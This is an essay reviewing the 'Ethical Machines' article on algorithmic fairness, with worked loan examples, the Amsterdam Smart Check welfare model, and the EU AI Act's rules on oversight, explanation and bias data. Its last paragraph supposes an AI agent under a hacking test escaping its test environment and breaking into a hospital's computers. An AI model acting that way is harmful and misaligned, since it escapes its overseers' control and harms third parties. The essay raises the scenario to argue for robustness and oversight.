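Hiding the protected attribute from the model, the simplest way to try to prevent discrimination, fails because other data can reveal it. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans in a segregated city, where 90 of the applicants from A and 10 of those from B live north of the river. If a bank lends to everyone in the northern postcodes and nobody else, it approves 90% of A and 10% of B without using anyone's group.

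Ignoring a protected attribute can also lead to mistakes. In 2018 Lepri and colleagues cited an example from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in which the most talented students in one culture study engineering and those in another study finance. An employer from the second culture who ignores this difference will pick the wrong people from the first. A bank that never records the attribute also can't easily check whether its approval rates differ between groups, and European law on sensitive data makes this harder.

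Statistical parity applies instead to the result, and requires the bank to approve each group at the same rate. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, as would 40 of the 100 in group B, and the bank knows who they are. If it makes 60 loans to each group, it has to refuse 20 people in A who would repay and lend to 20 in B who would default. An applicant who would repay then has a 75% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B.

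A defender of parity can answer that past discrimination may have caused the gap between 80 and 40, and that banks should bear some of the cost of closing it. This is a serious argument, but the 20 borrowers who default are also left worse off, with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record.

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. For loans, someone must first define a distance that measures how much any two applicants differ in ways relevant to lending. Their chances of getting a loan may then differ by no more than that distance. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule, because an applicant who scores 74.9% has no chance of a loan and one who scores 75.1% is certain to get it. To follow the rule, the bank would have to use a lottery for applicants near the cut-off. Deciding who defines the distance is harder,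 because whoever decides whether two people with equal incomes but different postcodes are "similar" has already decided most of what counts as fair.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues defined equality of opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires that, among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group gets one. If 80 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay, a bank that approves 75% of them lends to 60 in A and 30 in B. Lepri and colleagues list this after the individual definitions, which is confusing because it is a group criterion and doesn't guarantee anything to an individual applicant.

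It fixes the main fault of statistical parity because it allows a bank with perfect foresight to lend to everyone who would repay. As Lepri and colleagues noted in 2018, it also shifts the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the bank, which can respond by predicting better. But the bank has to know who would have repaid, and it never learns this about the people it refused.

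### Why the definitions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three fairness conditions. Calibration requires, for example, that about 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay a loan in each group. Balance for the positive class requires that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who would default.

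Suppose the bank's model gives only two scores, both calibrated, to a new set of applicants:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The 50 people in A who would repay have an average score of (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.68, while the 32 in B who would repay have an average of (16 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.2) / 32 = 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.75, the bank lends to 80% of those who would repay in A and 50% in B, although a given score means the same probability of repayment in both groups.

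A cleverer model can't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, x the average score of those people, and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives p(1 − x + y) = y.

If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in A and B. The equation then fixes p, so both groups must repay at the same rate, unless 1 − x + y = 0. That requires x = 1 and y = 0, meaning that the model predicts perfectly who will repay. All the conditions can therefore hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these is close to true. The theorem applies whether a loan officer or a computer makes the estimates.

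This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true because recorded re-arrest rates differ between the groups. Rudin criticises ProPublica for a separate claim, that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica inferred this from its own linear model, but COMPAS appears not to be linear.

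Lepri and colleagues conclude that choosing a fairness metric means "implicitly committing to a moral and political philosophy". They contrast Rawls's equality of opportunity with the libertarian Robert Nozick's view that removing society's biases may harm new groups of people. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem proves only that the bank has to choose, and they don't recommend a choice. But the choice determines which people bear the model's mistakes, and it is hard to see how anyone could make it without a moral view.

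### Two hard cases

Every definition that uses outcomes assumes that the bank has recorded the right outcome. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows what can happen when the recorded outcome is the wrong one, using an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Lepri and colleagues write that, for a given risk score, it "labels black patients as significantly sicker than white patients". This misstates the finding, which was that Black patients were actually sicker than white patients with the same score, so the algorithm understated their needs.

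Lepri and colleagues correctly report that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted the cost of care instead of health. Less money went to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so Black patients looked healthier than they were. A score that is well calibrated for cost can therefore be badly wrong about need. A bank would make a similar mistake if it used predicted profit to measure creditworthiness, since a borrower who keeps paying late fees may be very profitable.

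Amsterdam's "Smart Check", a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, is a better test of the article's programme because the city followed most of it. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It was an explainable boosting machine, one of the interpretable methods that Billa and colleagues tested. It used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age.

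The city wanted wrongly flagged people to make up the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on several measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
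| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse. Judging from the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. Even those base rates depend on the judgement of city staff, who may have been biased.

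The team then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked, grew.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Some of this may be chance, because the groups were small. The model also failed at its main task, because it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would have been easy to correct, but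 has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register now lists the model as out of use, but still includes the city's claim that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

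Openness and bias tests helped here by letting the city and outside journalists find the failure before the model became permanent. They did not settle whether the city should score applicants at all. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to stop, calling the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam has since gone back to using caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city also promised a report on the caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

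## Human autonomy and the European AI Act

European institutions were working on much the same problem as Lepri, Oliver and Pentland. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission presented seven requirements for AI, summarised on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. Lepri and colleagues published their article on 19 March 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act the following month, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act before its main duties for high-risk systems began to apply.

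The proposal for the Act came out in April 2021 and was presumably almost finished when the article appeared in March, so there is no reason to think from the dates that the article shaped it. The article does not engage with the Guidelines either, though it refers to the GDPR and mentions in passing that the Commission and many others had set up expert committees. Lepri and colleagues cite a survey by Jobin and colleagues for the content of such guidelines. The survey found a worldwide convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. The article's three requirements cover all of these except non-maleficence.

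### Seven requirements and three

| Guidelines, 2019 | Counterpart in *Ethical Machines*, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | None |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy with personal ownership of data |
| Transparency | Transparency with accountability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
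| Accountability | Transparency with accountability |

The article goes further than the Guidelines on one point, because it calls for people to own their data. The Guidelines include privacy and legitimate access to data, but not ownership. They go further than the article on accountability, because they include accessible redress, whereas Lepri and colleagues ask only for clarity about who is responsible.

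An article about decisions on individuals can reasonably leave out environmental well-being, but omitting robustness is more serious. Lepri and colleagues describe attacks on models, such as stickers that make a driverless car misread a traffic sign, as a risk, but they never make robustness a requirement. The Guidelines also count accuracy as part of robustness. Amsterdam's interpretable welfare model, for instance, was no better than caseworkers at its main task. Even if it had passed every bias test, it would have met the article's requirements for transparency and fairness without being worth using.

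### Autonomy and oversight

Of the missing requirements, human agency is the closest to the article's own aims. Lepri and colleagues want AI systems that "preserve human autonomy", but they don't define autonomy or give a method for preserving it. They describe psychological targeting, in which a company infers someone's personality in order to influence that person's behaviour, and classify it as a violation of privacy. But it threatens autonomy at least as much as privacy, and would still threaten autonomy if the person had willingly shared the data.

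Some of the article's tools do help. A data cooperative gives applicants a say over what a lender sees, and explanations help them decide when to object. But an objection achieves little unless somebody has to consider it. *Ethical Machines* cites the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22, which addresses this by giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to the European requirements, calls the Article 22 right key to user autonomy.

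The guide treats human oversight separately from autonomy, and there can easily be one without the other. If a loan officer can override any score, the bank has oversight, but the refused applicant has gained no power, and the officer might use the override to refuse people the model would have approved. Conversely, an applicant who can withhold phone records or insist on a fresh hearing has some autonomy even if nobody at the bank supervises the model.

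The AI Act mostly regulates oversight. Article 14, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

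- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight is supposed to deal especially with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The remaining risks are presumably the hardest to catch. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but checking that a busy loan officer will recognise a bad score takes an experiment, and Article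 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the officer must catch.

The experiments so far are not reassuring. In the loan study by He and colleagues, many participants gave up a correct answer when the advice was wrong, and explanations made this worse. Expertise reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

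Overseers can also overturn correct decisions, so the more accurate a model is, the more selective they have to be to reduce mistakes overall. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applicants, and the officer overrides 40% of its mistakes, about the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. That corrects 40 decisions, but if the officer also overrides more than 40 of the 900 correct ones, or about 4.4%, the bank would make fewer mistakes without the officer. With a model that is right about only 700 applicants, the officer corrects 120 decisions and could override up to 17% of the correct ones before doing net harm.

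Oversight is still useful, because an officer may learn something that isn't in the data and can halt a system that has plainly broken down. Somebody also has to answer to the applicant. But the evidence gives reason not to treat human approval as a substitute for an accurate and fair model.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would miss 60% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 36%. Two people looking at the same convincing match probably make similar mistakes, so the share they both miss would be higher. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Someone can lose their liberty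 because of a false match in those areas.

### Protection and uptake

The Act explicitly aims to increase the adoption of AI, which Lepri and colleagues deny is their own aim. According to Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The European Commission reasons in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a lack of trust may slow down adoption by businesses, citizens and public authorities. This is almost exactly the "pragmatic and utilitarian" motive that Lepri and colleagues reject.

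A defender of the Act can point to the rest of the same sentence, which also requires a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. The Act also bans some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, which would make little sense if its only aim were to increase sales. And a law that makes lenders treat applicants better is worth having even if the legislators hoped it would increase software sales.

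Lepri and colleagues also care about adoption. They call the opportunity to improve decisions "huge" and think that society shouldn't miss it. If there is a difference, I think it lies in what happens when protection becomes burdensome. Someone who wants AI only where it serves people can say that an unsafe system should wait, but a legislator who also wants uptake has a reason to delay the safeguards instead, as the EU did in 2026.

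### The right to an explanation

Lepri and colleagues write that the GDPR "highlighted a 'right to an explanation'", but they don't mention that the existence of this right was in dispute. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued that it didn't exist. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general description of how the system works.

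The EU's highest court largely settled what companies must disclose about automated assessments in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Another Austrian court then asked the EU court what exactly the company had to provide.

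*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, says that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

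Lepri and colleagues were broadly right about automated decisions, as the judgment showed four years later. But the judgment may also be a problem for one of their remedies, which is to explain a black-box model through a simpler model that imitates it. Where the two models disagree, a lender can hardly present the simpler one as the principles "actually applied".

A company can still invoke trade secrets, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. This seems a better compromise than the open-source laws that Lepri and colleagues favour, because it helps the person with the complaint without revealing the model to competitors. Its weakness is that a customer has to go to court over €10 a month.

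Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

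Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the article matters only to people whom the GDPR leaves without an explanation. That could still be a large group. If a loan officer seriously considers the model's score of 72% together with other evidence before refusing a loan, the decision may not be solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

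People can't ask for an explanation if they don't know that an AI system was involved in a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, therefore proposes that official guidelines require deployers to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. It also proposes that anyone who gets no proper explanation be able to file a formal complaint. Both proposals would help applicants more than a finer definition of "meaningful" would.

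### Sensitive data for finding bias

A bank needs data on ethnic origin to check its model for ethnic bias, but the GDPR generally prohibits it from using such data. The GDPR's "special categories" also include religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, as the annotations to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* explain. They do not include age or gender.

The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union moved this exception into a new Article 4a in 2026 and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The conditions are strict:

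- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner;
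- its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions protect applicants from a bank that collects their religion "for fairness" and then uses it for marketing, but they may also hinder good audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a bank from giving the data to an independent auditor or a journalist. A bank that deletes the data after one correction also can't repeat the check a year later without collecting the data again. A single check is not enough, because bias can change, as it did in Amsterdam's model, where it reversed between the first version and the pilot.

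Article 4a is also only a permission for deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk. It explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in these cases. Another article will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but this requirement doesn't apply yet.

### What applies now

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the amended dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
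|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency about chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit |
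| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, when the amendment entered into force. Article 14 will apply only from the last two dates. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. In practice, people probably can't rely on it before then.

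The delay is 16 months for the listed areas and a year for products. The European Union justifies it in the amendment's preamble by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This is a fair point, because a duty does little good if nobody can interpret or enforce it. Without standards, each company has to guess what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its account, only a handful of countries had formally notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement.

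However, the delay disadvantages people who apply for loans and jobs in the meantime, and they did nothing to cause it. According to the preamble, the amendment doesn't reduce the level of protection. That is hard to believe of a 16-month gap, even though the GDPR and discrimination law still apply. The effects can also last longer than the delay itself, because a system already on the market on the starting date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting those duties, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

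The amendment immediately weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but now they only have to support its development. Lepri and colleagues regard education as the remedy for opacity caused by a lack of technical skill, and Article 14 depends on overseers who understand the systems they oversee. Giving companies more time to meet a difficult standard is easier to defend than lowering the standard for staff training.

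### General-purpose models and agents

*Ethical Machines* assumes that an organisation uses a model for a known kind of decision about a known person. A general-purpose model doesn't fit this assumption, because it can write a letter, assess a job application or run a computer. Its developer can't test for equal approval rates without knowing what people will use it to approve.

Oliver has since co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter, which bears Oliver's name, commits signatories to document details such as a model's training data and energy use, and to share them with businesses that build on the model and, on request, with the authorities. The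 code encourages companies to consider publishing this information but doesn't oblige them to, so someone a bank has refused may never see it.

The 2021 article contains little about AI safety in the sense of keeping capable systems under control. The attacks on models it discusses come from outsiders who steal data or trick a system. Its conclusion warns of a "feared tyranny of Artificial Intelligence" alongside mass surveillance, but its remedies address what companies and governments do with algorithms.

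Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, raise a different problem. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills, and the agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers. No model has scored the hospital, so equal approval rates would not protect it, and neither would an explanation of the agent's choices. Robustness and human oversight might protect it, and these are two of the requirements that the article leaves out.
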